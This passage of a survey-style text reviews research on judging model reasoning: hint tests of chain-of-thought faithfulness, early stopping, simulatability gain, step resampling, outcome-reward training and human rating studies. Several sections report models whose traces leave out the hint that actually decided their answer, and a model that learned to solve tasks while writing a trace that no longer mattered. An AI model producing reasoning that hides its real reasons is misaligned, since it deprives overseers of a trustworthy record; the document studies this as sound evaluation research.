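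*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Among answers that the hint changed, the share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Earlier work that Young cites found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

It is hard to settle what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave acknowledgement rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) added a sentence to medical questions claiming that most colleagues favoured a certain wrong option. One model then wrote that "colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma". The trace mentions the colleagues only as agreeing with the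 model's own clinical argument, so a reader would not guess that the added sentence had determined the answer.

An evaluator's findings also depend on which text they can see. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning trace contained words related to the hint but the visible answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did. An evaluator who saw only the visible answer would therefore miss most of the evidence.

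If a hint changed the model's answer and the trace leaves the hint out, the trace is unfaithful in an important respect. This is the clearest negative result any trace test can give. The tester has to make sure that the hint caused the change, since a model may sometimes give the hinted answer without the hint.

Passing a hint test shows much less, because the test covers only one influence, which the tester planted, and a model can acknowledge that influence in its trace while misdescribing everything else. Success with one kind of hint may not extend to another. In a study of logic puzzles that Young cites, DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) mentions a method that gained 35 percentage points on hint tests but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. Hints also sway newer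 models less often, which leaves fewer cases to study.

### Stopping the trace early

If a model has settled on its answer before it writes the trace, the trace did not produce that answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by cutting a trace off after each sentence and making the model answer at once. This gives a series of answers, starting with the one the model gives before it has written any of the trace.

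For Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. When the task was to choose a software tool, the answer almost never changed.

These figures probably understate how much traces matter. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers recorded only the most likely option at each point, so a trace that raised that option's probability from 40% to 99% would count as having made no change.

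If a model reaches its answer early, the evaluator cannot assume that the written steps produced it, but the trace could still be accurate. For example, a model could add 8 and 6 internally and then write out the same sum, which would make the trace unnecessary but accurate.

If the answer changes late in the trace, the text probably matters. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) supports this with a more direct experiment. Three models included a certain element in their answers over 99% of the time. When the researchers inserted a hint against it into the trace, the two Qwen models included it less than 15% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 26% or 44% of the time, depending on the hint. But a trace can affect the answer and still omit a reason. For example, a model swayed by the professor might need every step of its trace to build a case for B, yet never mention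 the professor.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Another approach is to ask whether an explanation is any use for predicting what the model does next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected their answers and explanations. A second model then had to predict how the first would answer for a slightly different patient. It did this once without the explanation and once with it. The *normalized simulatability gain* is

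(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it).

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 30%, which is the share of errors they remove. A negative gain means the explanations made the predictions worse.

The changed questions came from real records that differed from the original in at most two features, which avoids most of the problems with unnatural inputs. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain for 18 models ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Reasoning traces led to the same conclusion as explanations written for users.

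This is good evidence that the explanations contain real information about how the models behave, but weaker evidence that the models are reporting their own reasoning. When the researchers swapped each explanation for one by a different model that had given the same answer, the average gain for a family of models ranged from 28.0% to 33.2%, compared with 30.2% to 35.9% when models explained themselves. So most of the benefit seems to come from things another capable model could have written, and only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points from a model explaining itself.

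The average also hides some bad failures. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, explaining that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Across models, the gain was only 6.0% on such dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on predicting diabetes.

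An explanation can also predict well without naming the true cause. An explanation that mentions income could help predict a model that really uses postcodes, if the changed questions alter both together. The choice of changed questions therefore matters a lot. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped both people and model judges, but how much they helped depended on how the researchers built the questions.

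Karvonen and colleagues used a harder set of cases, which they found by looking for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one, Gemma 3 27B gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) in a piece of code as 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts because the code's two parameters had misleading names, "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

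They then asked another model to predict which edits would change such behaviour, with and without records from inside the model. Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into English, did not improve the predictions, and neither did two other methods. The descriptions usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but for edits that did change the behaviour, they linked the two causally in only 0.6% of cases. This is discouraging for the use of these descriptions as a record of the model's reasons.

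### Measuring each step by resampling

The tests so far assess a whole trace or explanation, but a judge also wants to know which steps in a trace mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* by having the model continue from the same point many times.

Let s be the question plus all the steps written so far, and let a be the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model will reach a given final answer if it continues from s. Q(s, a) is the same probability once step a is in place. The *advantage* of the step is the difference:

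A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The final answer can be the correct one or the one the model originally gave. The researchers mostly use the model's original answer, because they want to know what led the model to it, whether or not it is correct. They estimate each probability by letting the model finish 50 times and counting how often it reaches that answer.

Their main example is a trace for a competition geometry problem. At one step, the model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup and decides to check again. Later, it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. This second step uncovered a sign error and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42. The first step did not change the probability, though the two look equally important on the page.

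Differences that large are easy to detect, but smaller ones are not. With 50 samples and a true probability of 50%, an estimate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 10. A trace with hundreds of steps would contain many apparent effects that were only noise. Du and colleagues therefore look for points where the probability changes and then stays at its new level. They call a step consequential if there is at least a 95% chance that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. In traces that Qwen3-1.7B wrote with its thinking mode off, only about 2% of steps were consequential.

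A model may still need a step that has an advantage of zero. For example, if a model has to add 1879 and 76 and always gets the sum right, writing the sum down has zero advantage because the model was always going to write it, but the answer may still depend on it. Early stopping measures something different, since it prevents the model from writing any more.

A large advantage is also limited evidence, because it shows that the text changed the model's likely result but not that the model used the step as a reader would assume.

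Du and colleagues also combined their method with a hint test. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 stories about moral conflicts, with and without a cue towards one verdict. At least one step was consequential in 58% of responses without the cue, but in only 15% with it. So in most of the cued responses, no step made much difference, including any step that acknowledged the cue. Such a trace could pass the hint test even though its reasoning contributed almost nothing.

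The method takes a lot of computation. Explaining a single answer with a 300-step trace requires 15,000 continuations. Like early stopping, the method also requires the evaluator to give the model a partial trace and have it continue from there. Outside evaluators cannot do this with the leading commercial models, so they mostly have to rely on tests that use hints or changed questions.

### Finding the important steps from the text

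Identifying the consequential steps would take much less compute if a judge could do it by reading. Du and colleagues tested four Qwen models as judges, scoring each by whether the steps it ranked highest were the consequential ones. Because the labels came from a limited number of samples, even a perfect judge would not get a perfect score, so they estimated a realistic ceiling by using half of the samples to predict the labels from the other half.

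The best judge scored one-ninth of the ceiling on one set of problems and one-sixth on another. Training models specifically for the task helped, but mainly when the final answer was wrong. On the first set, the trained models scored 0.28 to 0.30 when the answer was wrong (ceiling about 0.6) and 0.065 to 0.10 when it was right (ceiling 0.51 to 0.64).

The better result for wrong answers may be partly an artefact, because the consequential step in those responses is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to find. Right answers matter more for judging acceptability, since they are where we need to know whether the model succeeded for a good reason.

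These judges were fairly small models, and a leading model might do better. However, the larger trained models were hardly better than the smaller ones, which suggests that much of the information is not in the text. A judge may approve a step that looks decisive but made no difference.

### Training that rewards only the final answer

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, whatever the trace contains. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found that this training often doesn't make traces more faithful, even though a model that needs its trace can earn more reward by writing a useful one.

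They used a finer version of early stopping. Let p_k be the probability of the answer after the first k tokens of the trace, and p_T its probability after all T tokens. Their measure of causal importance is

(1 ÷ T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T),

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A score near 0 means that the answer was about as likely at the start of the trace as at the end. Unlike a record of the top answer alone, this picks up gradual changes in probability.

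They also measured whether the trace was enough to determine an answer. Another model read the trace, with the stated answer removed, and tried to answer with and without seeing the question. If its two answers matched, the trace counted as sufficient. (This is a different measure from the sufficiency of highlighted words.)

After training on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks, Qwen2.5-3B was generally more accurate, but the causal importance of its reasoning trace fell on 19 tasks and the trace's sufficiency fell on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without a trace did about as well. Qwen2.5-3B seems to have learned to solve those tasks without the trace while continuing to write one.

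This was a small model working mostly on puzzles, so the proportions may not hold for leading models. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite earlier work in which rewarding the final answer had the opposite effect at first, making traces more faithful before the improvement levelled off.

The problem looks fixable. On eight tasks where both scores were close to zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on 64 traces from a stronger model, then rewarded correct answers as before. Causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of about 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Adding either measure to the reward also worked, with little or no loss of accuracy. But a score is less convincing as a test once developers have trained the model to raise it. A model could raise its causal importance by committing to an answer later in the trace. The researchers checked for one such trick,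 repeating the question in the trace to raise sufficiency, and the improvement remained.

Training for shorter traces has a different effect. Lewis-Lim and colleagues rewarded three models for correct answers while limiting the length of their traces in various ways. Simulatability gain fell in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the models had become less consistent, but the traces still mostly revealed when a user's views or a misleading cue had changed the answer. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and almost nobody else, and its traces described glucose as the deciding factor. After one version of the training, its traces still treated glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers followed glucose much less reliably, and the gain on those patients fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. An evaluator who ran only the hint test would have missed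 this change in the answers, and one who measured only the gain might have blamed the traces for the fall.

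## Asking people to judge the reasoning

A record of a model's reasoning can be faithful even if the reasons are bad. The obvious way to judge the reasons is to ask people, which works reasonably well when the fault is glaring, as with "Posting" and "Host". But people's answers depend a lot on what they see first and which question they are asked.

### A rating procedure, step by step

Cho and colleagues needed human labels to test TOWER, their program for judging explanations automatically, and their way of collecting the labels is a useful template. They took eight ready-made text classifiers that sort things like news stories, tweets and film reviews, ran LIME on 1,000 texts for each, and picked 501 of the results. Three of the researchers acted as judges:

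1. A judge reads the text and a list of the possible classes, and chooses a class.
2. The judge then sees the explanation, which consists of the top ten words from LIME, highlighted in the text, with their scores.
3. The judge labels the explanation "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" or "undefined".
4. Another judge independently does the same.
5. If their labels differ, the third judge labels the case too, and the majority decides.

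Asking judges to classify the text first forces them to read it. Otherwise a judge could approve "superb" and "moving" as reasons to call a review positive without noticing that the reviewer was being sarcastic. This step also catches misreadings. When a judge chose the wrong class, the researchers dropped the case without telling the judge. The "undefined" label lets judges who are unsure avoid guessing. Using the third judge only for disputes takes less work than having three people label everything.

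The researchers expected most explanations to be good, so they chose the 501 cases to include roughly equal numbers that TOWER had classified as trustworthy, untrustworthy and undefined, instead of sampling purely at random. They let each share vary by up to 7.5 percentage points so that the judges wouldn't know exactly how many of each to expect. The judges knew how TOWER worked, so outsiders would have been a safer choice, although the judges had instructions to ignore this knowledge and rely on their own intuition.

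| | Cases |
|---|---|
| Chosen at the start | 501 |
| Dropped because a judge picked the wrong class | 139 |
| Dropped because no two judges agreed on the label | 15 |
| Dropped by mistake | 19 |
| **Left** | **328** |
| Trustworthy | 293 (89%) |
| Untrustworthy | 21 (6%) |
| Undefined | 14 (4%) |

By excluding the 139 cases, the procedure may throw out some of the most suspicious ones. These are texts that at least one careful reader misclassified and the classifier got right. Sometimes the reader simply made a mistake, but sometimes the text may contain no good evidence for the right class, and then the classifier is more likely to have used a shortcut. I would keep these cases and report them separately.

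In 15 cases, no two of the three judges chose the same label. Because there were only three labels, each of these cases had one judge who thought the explanation was untrustworthy and another who thought it was fine. That is a lot of disagreement compared with the final total of 21 untrustworthy cases.

### Too few bad cases

Only those 21 cases test whether a judge, human or automatic, can recognise bad reasons. Thirteen come from two collections of reviews (Amazon and Rotten Tomatoes). One comes from the newsgroup posts, the classic source of bad reasons, and none come from the tweets.

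A judge who accepts everything would be right on 293 of the 314 cases with a definite label, or 93%. Specificity, the share of bad cases a judge rejects, therefore matters a lot here, but the 21 bad cases are too few to measure it well. If a judge rejected 10 of them, the best estimate of specificity would be 48%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 28% to 68%. That judge might miss anywhere from about a third to nearly three-quarters of bad cases.

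At the same rate, finding 100 bad cases would mean starting with about 2,400 texts, and two people would have to read and label most of them. The 6% is not an estimate of how often these classifiers have bad reasons, because TOWER's verdicts influenced which cases went into the sample.

### Measuring agreement between judges

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases that two judges label the same way. When nearly all cases are good, this share is high even for judges who can't tell good from bad. Suppose two judges each accept 90 explanations out of 100:

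| | Judge B accepts | Judge B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge A accepts** | 84 | 6 |
| **Judge A rejects** | 6 | 4 |

They agree on 88 cases, which sounds good. But if each had picked 10 cases to reject at random, they would have agreed on 82% on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa here is (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. The low figure is fair, because B rejected only four of the ten explanations that A rejected. If each judge had accepted half of the explanations, the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76.

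Correcting for chance agreement matters less when agreement is nearly perfect. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), annotators checked 800 pieces of written reasoning for errors and agreed on 96.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.87. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement.

Evaluators should calculate kappa from the labels judges give independently, before any discussion or casting vote. A high kappa doesn't show that the judges are right, because two judges with the same blind spot will agree with each other.

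### The husky experiment

The 2016 experiment with the husky classifier is the best-known demonstration that people can judge a model's reasons. The 27 students first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations and answered again.

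Three independent readers decided whether each student had mentioned snow or the background as something the classifier might be using. The number who mentioned it rose from 12 to 25, while the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. Only two students failed to mention the background the second time, so at least one of the three who still trusted the classifier did so despite noticing the problem.

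The experiment is mostly of historical interest now. No group answered twice without explanations, so some of the improvement could have come from a second look at the photographs. There was also no good classifier for comparison, so explanations that made people distrust every classifier would have produced the same fall in trust. The classifier's flaw, its reliance on snow, was also very easy to spot.

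### Judging the reasoning by its conclusion

Written reasoning is harder to judge because it comes with an argument for its own conclusion. Park and colleagues tested how well people find errors in it. They used 400 everyday moral situations, each with a photograph and a short description, and had GPT-4V write step-by-step reasoning that ended in a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable. They left some of these chains of reasoning unchanged and introduced one error into each of the others by removing an important step, reversing a claim so that the chain contradicted itself, or adding a detail that was in neither the photograph nor the text.

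Each of 800 crowdworkers saw one chain and said whether it contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
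| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and inventions but missed most omissions. The wording of the question may partly explain this, since a missing step isn't obviously a "factual or logical error", and some readers may have thought the step too obvious to need stating. The result is still worrying, because omissions were also the most common error the researchers found in reasoning from six models with no planted errors.

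The figures look worse if errors are rare. Suppose that 100 chains out of 1,000 lack an important step and the other 900 have no errors. People would flag about 39 of the 100 and about 140 of the 900, so only 39 of the 179 flags, or 22%, would be right. If half of the chains lacked a step, 72% of the flags would be right. We therefore can't tell how much to trust one person's report of an error until we know roughly how common errors are, and in most evaluations that is what we are trying to find out.

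People's trust in the system had a correlation of 0.82 with their agreement with its verdict. Park and colleagues take this to mean that trust mainly reflects whether people like the verdict, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. I think that is partly right, but the correlation alone is weak support. Anyone who thinks a verdict is wrong has a good reason not to trust the system with similar cases. Each person also answered the two questions one after the other, which tends to make answers more alike.

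Separating the chains by verdict reveals more. The researchers gave half the chains a verdict that matched the label in the dataset the situations came from, and the other half the opposite verdict.

| Reasoning | Reported an error, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict | Trust, right verdict | Trust, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
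| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

People did respond to the reasoning. When the verdict was right, an invented detail lowered average trust from 4.45 to 3.02. But a wrong verdict lowered it to 1.97 even with no planted error. A wrong verdict also made people report more errors of every kind, including in clean chains. They seem to have become readier to call something an error, but no better at telling flawed chains from clean ones. For example, the gap in reported errors between chains with contradictions and clean chains was 51 points with a right verdict and 55 with a wrong one.

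Some of the 27% may have been right, because a chain that reaches the wrong moral verdict presumably contains a mistake, even if it has none of the three errors the researchers looked for.

This problem may also affect the labels that Cho and colleagues collected. They used only correct predictions and dropped every case in which a judge chose the wrong class, so the judges already agreed with the classifier in all 328 remaining cases. The crowdworkers overlooked the most errors when they already agreed with the conclusion. The effect may be much smaller for lists of words than for moral arguments, but I would treat the 89% as a generous figure.

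Tone also affected how often people reported errors. The researchers reworded chains to sound hesitant ("might", "perhaps") or certain ("definitely", "it is evident that"). People reported an error in 50.4% of the hesitant chains and 40.5% of the certain ones, though their agreement and trust hardly changed.

### Whether explanations help people spot wrong answers

People also use a model's reasoning to decide whether its answer is right. Palod and colleagues tested this with their science and mathematics exam problems. They recruited high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, and assigned 25 to each of five conditions. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

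The conditions differed in what people saw besides the answer. The one-sided explanation argued only that the answer was right.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
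| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The researchers conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their own figures don't support this for traces. People accepted wrong answers just as often with a trace as with no explanation, and they accepted right answers much more often. The difference between the two acceptance rates, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, was the same for traces as for two-sided arguments, and so was overall accuracy, at 60.4%.

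They also calculate "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest when people saw no explanation (47.3%) and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other conditions, so every kind of explanation helped a little by this measure.

The case against one-sided explanations is somewhat better, since people accepted more wrong answers with them than with nothing, but the increase is under four points. Each percentage in the table rests on about 100 judgements, so two conditions would have to differ by about 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The difference would have to be even larger because the judgements came in groups of eight from the same person. None of the gaps in accepting wrong answers is that large. Only the increases in accepting right answers, with a trace and with a one-sided explanation, come close. This evidence makes it reasonable to prefer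 two-sided arguments, but the experiment was too small to establish that they work better.

Participants said that the one-sided explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the trace. Yet the explanation, unlike the trace, came from a model that hadn't produced the answer. People who found a trace helpful accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged correctly 55.8% of the time. Those who found it unhelpful accepted the answer 35.6% of the time and judged correctly 66.7% of the time. People's ratings of helpfulness are therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation helped them.

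Explanations had a clearly better effect in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers when they saw an explanation from a language model, and with 62.5% when they saw only the answer. They also recovered from 47.5% of its wrong answers, up from 27.5%. One likely reason is that an LSAT logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument, while a physics problem requires outside knowledge. If so, people should judge reasoning better when they can check each step themselves.

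### Lay judges and expert judges

Lay people can judge a model's reasoning well enough when the fault is a matter of common knowledge. In the same paper as the husky experiment, crowdworkers with no expertise in machine learning looked at the newsgroup classifier's explanations and deleted words that seemed irrelevant to religion. Three rounds of deleting and retraining took under 11 minutes of a person's time in total, and the resulting classifiers did much better on the web pages. The workers also tended to choose the same words: of about 200 deleted in each sequence of three rounds, 174 were chosen by at least half of them.

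Judging medical reasoning takes medical knowledge, so several recent studies have used clinicians as judges. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 37 physicians assess analyses of nine cases. Each case had nine analyses, six by language models and three by doctors, which the researchers had rewritten in a uniform style. Physicians whose specialty matched the case gave slightly lower scores than the others, but the differences were not statistically significant. With only nine cases, this comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

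The physicians' agreement on how to rank the analyses varied by case, from 0.39 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was lowest for a rare disease that affects several organ systems and for a common heart condition, so rarity alone does not explain the low agreement.

When the researchers checked their rating scale, they found a correlation of 0.76 between scores for the soundness of the reasoning and scores for the accuracy of the diagnosis. Some correlation is expected, because sound reasoning should lead to more accurate diagnoses. But the physicians could see the reference diagnosis while they scored the reasoning, and at least some of them probably gave higher scores to reasoning that reached it.

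Agreement between judges can also fall to zero. In *Intelligence without intuition*, Knauer, Kalmring and Rodner (2026) asked five physiotherapy lecturers to rate how three language models reasoned about patients with low-back pain. Median ratings were 8 or 9 out of 10. The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than differences between the judges. It was 0.12 overall and 0.00 for conceptual reasoning, the quality the researchers cared about most and had given the most explicit instructions for. By contrast, the physicians who used the detailed criteria of Ajmal M. and colleagues reached 0.802.

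Better criteria may explain part of that contrast, but the material also differed. Ajmal M. and colleagues had removed clues from their cases, so the answers ranged from excellent to hopeless. The physiotherapists saw answers that were nearly all fairly good, and an intraclass correlation is always low when the items hardly differ. Their ratings can't show which answer was best, but they also don't show that the physiotherapists disagreed widely about the general standard.

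Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by a model's wrong verdict. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

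*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether clinicians read a model's explanation critically. In the study, 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. But GPT-4 was itself a little more accurate when it wrote out its steps. In the cases where its diagnosis and explanation were equally right or equally wrong in every format, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect.

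The correctness of the explanation also made less difference than the correctness of the diagnosis. Radiologists who trust an explanation because its conclusion looks right are doing much the same thing as the crowdworkers did with the moral verdicts.

### Getting better judgements

If knowing the model's verdict changes which errors people see, evaluators can withhold it for as long as possible. With highlighted words, the judge could see the text and the highlights but not the predicted class, and say which class the words support. With a reasoning trace, the judge could assess the steps before seeing the final answer, then say whether the answer follows from them. Withholding the answer won't work perfectly, because most traces make their conclusion obvious well before the end. None of these experiments tested this approach.

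Park and colleagues suggest instead looking more closely at the reasoning whenever a person disagrees with the model's verdict. This would take little effort, but by their own figures it would direct attention away from the cases that most need a second look, which are those where everyone accepts the verdict. People missed 69% of omissions when the verdict was right and 52% when it was wrong.

**Planting known errors** deals with the shortage of bad cases and shows how good each judge is. Evaluators mix flawed and clean records into the real material without telling the judges which are which, then calculate each judge's sensitivity and specificity. For written reasoning, they can use the method from the moral experiment, which is to find a sentence that the verdict depends on and delete it, reverse it or add an unsupported detail. They also need to check that the change introduced the intended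 error and no others. When two people examined a sample of the altered chains, 95.8% contained the intended error, and 3.3% contained another error as well. For classifiers, evaluators can train one on data with a deliberate shortcut, such as the snow in the wolf pictures.

Planted errors are probably easier to find than natural ones, since each is a single local change to an otherwise clean argument. Judges' scores on them are therefore best read as an upper limit on how well they find natural errors. Evaluators should keep the number of planted errors fairly low, because judges who find an error in every other chain will start to expect one.

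**Show arguments for and against.** Two-sided arguments gave the lowest acceptance of wrong answers in the exam experiment, although the difference could be chance. The radiologists' results suggest that the format matters. One group saw a list of GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification. When the first diagnosis was wrong, these radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, compared with about 25% to 31% in the groups that saw a single diagnosis. These rates are rough because GPT-4's first choice was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases, and because they include radiologists who may have made the same mistake independently. Still, a list of alternatives contains only arguments in favor, so an evaluator who wants judges to be critical should include the best objection to the model's actual answer.

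**Open questions about flaws reveal more than trust scores.** In the moral experiment, people who missed a planted error gave an average trust score of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for clean chains, while those who noticed it gave 1.99. A trust score therefore can't show whether a judge checked the reasoning and found it sound or simply missed the problem. The physiotherapists' scores were useless for comparing answers, but the physiotherapists gave specific criticisms when Knauer and colleagues asked where they saw weaknesses in the reasoning. For example, they noticed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had switched from a slipped disc to sacroiliac joint pain without referring to its earlier hypothesis.

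A question like that will lead people to report faults that aren't there. The remedy is to have each judge identify the wrong step, or say what is missing and where it belongs, and then have someone else check that specific claim. Checking one alleged error takes much less time than rereading the whole trace, and it is necessary if 78% of flags are going to be wrong.

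## Scoring highlighted words and image regions automatically

Human judging is too slow for everyday use. Cho and colleagues had to process 501 explanations to find 21 bad ones, and a company with a million classified messages can't ask people to read them all. Researchers have therefore written programs that score highlighted words or image regions. Some compare the highlights with evidence that people marked in advance, while others need only the name of the class. They all depend on the assumption that the highlights faithfully reflect what the model relied on.

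### Measuring overlap with marked evidence

Suppose a classifier correctly labels this hotel review as negative: "The room was dirty, the staff were rude and we left early." An annotator marked "dirty", "rude", "left" and "early" as the evidence. The explanation method highlights "dirty", "rude", "room", "staff" and "was", so two words appear in both lists.

*Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) uses three measures of overlap, each ranging from 0 to 1. The measures count words in text and pixels in images.

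| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation precision | Share of the highlighted words that people also marked | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40 |
| Coverage | Share of the marked words that the explanation also highlighted | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | Words in both lists ÷ words in at least one | 2 ÷ 7 = 0.29 |

Precision and coverage are each easy to maximise alone. Highlighting the whole review gives a coverage of 1, and highlighting only "rude" gives a precision of 1. IoU is stricter because it can never exceed precision or coverage.

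The scores also depend on how many words the explanation lists. Tung and colleagues required a precision of at least 0.5 for posts about mental health and hate speech, and the prediction for the hotel review would fail that test. If the explanation listed only "dirty", "rude" and "room", precision would be 0.67 and the same prediction would pass. Tung and colleagues used the ten most influential words in each post, so if annotators had marked only four words, precision could not exceed 0.4, however good the classifier's reasons were.

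Images have a similar problem, because annotators often just draw a box around the object. If the box fills 80% of the photograph, highlights scattered at random will have a precision of about 0.8. Evaluators can account for this by comparing each score with the score that random highlights of the same size would get.

### Sorting predictions with Shared Interest

Boggust and colleagues combine the overlap measures with whether the prediction was correct, which gives eight categories. The examples in the table come from their tests on photographs.

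| Overlap | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | *Human aligned*: the model relies on almost the whole trailer truck | *Confuser*: it relies on the moped but predicts "motor scooter" |
| High precision, low coverage | *Sufficient subset*: it recognises a tractor mainly by the tyre | *Insufficient subset*: it relies on the faces of two dogs in a shopping cart and predicts "whippet" |
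| High coverage, low precision | *Context dependent*: it relies on a streetcar and the tracks | *Context confusion*: it relies on a truck and the field beside it and predicts "harvester" |
| Low IoU | *Sufficient context*: it recognises a snowmobile by the rider's helmet | *Distractor*: it relies on a building behind a moped and predicts "church" |

Sufficient context is probably the most useful category for finding shortcuts, because accuracy tests count predictions in this category as successes. Some wrong predictions are due more to the labels than to the model. For example, the photograph with the moped does contain a church, but the dataset allows only one label per picture.

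The researchers applied the categories to a melanoma classifier and spent 30 minutes going through them with a dermatologist. Some correct predictions relied on skin just outside the lesion, which the dermatologist found interesting because cancerous cells can lie beyond the pigmented edge. Others relied on artefacts that appeared only in the dataset's benign images. The dermatologist said "I would discard the model" after seeing how many predictions relied on such features.

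The session involved only one dermatologist, and the researchers did not compare it with random browsing of the same images. In an article by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, Boggust also cautions that the method inherits any flaws in the heat maps. The session does illustrate well that low overlap has no fixed meaning. The dermatologist needed medical knowledge to see that skin near a lesion might be good evidence and that an artefact was not.

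### Problems with marked evidence

Boggust and colleagues also showed their system to a machine learning researcher who had studied a collection of beer reviews. The researcher found reviews with incomplete or incorrect annotations among the correct predictions with low overlap, and had never noticed such problems before.

Carton and colleagues found such gaps in several collections. In one case, the task was to check the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator marked the release date but not the album's title. When the model was given only the marked evidence, the probability it assigned to its original prediction fell by more than 99 percentage points. In the Wikipedia comment with two insults, a model that relied on the insult the annotator missed would score 0 on all three overlap measures, even though that insult is a good reason for its prediction.

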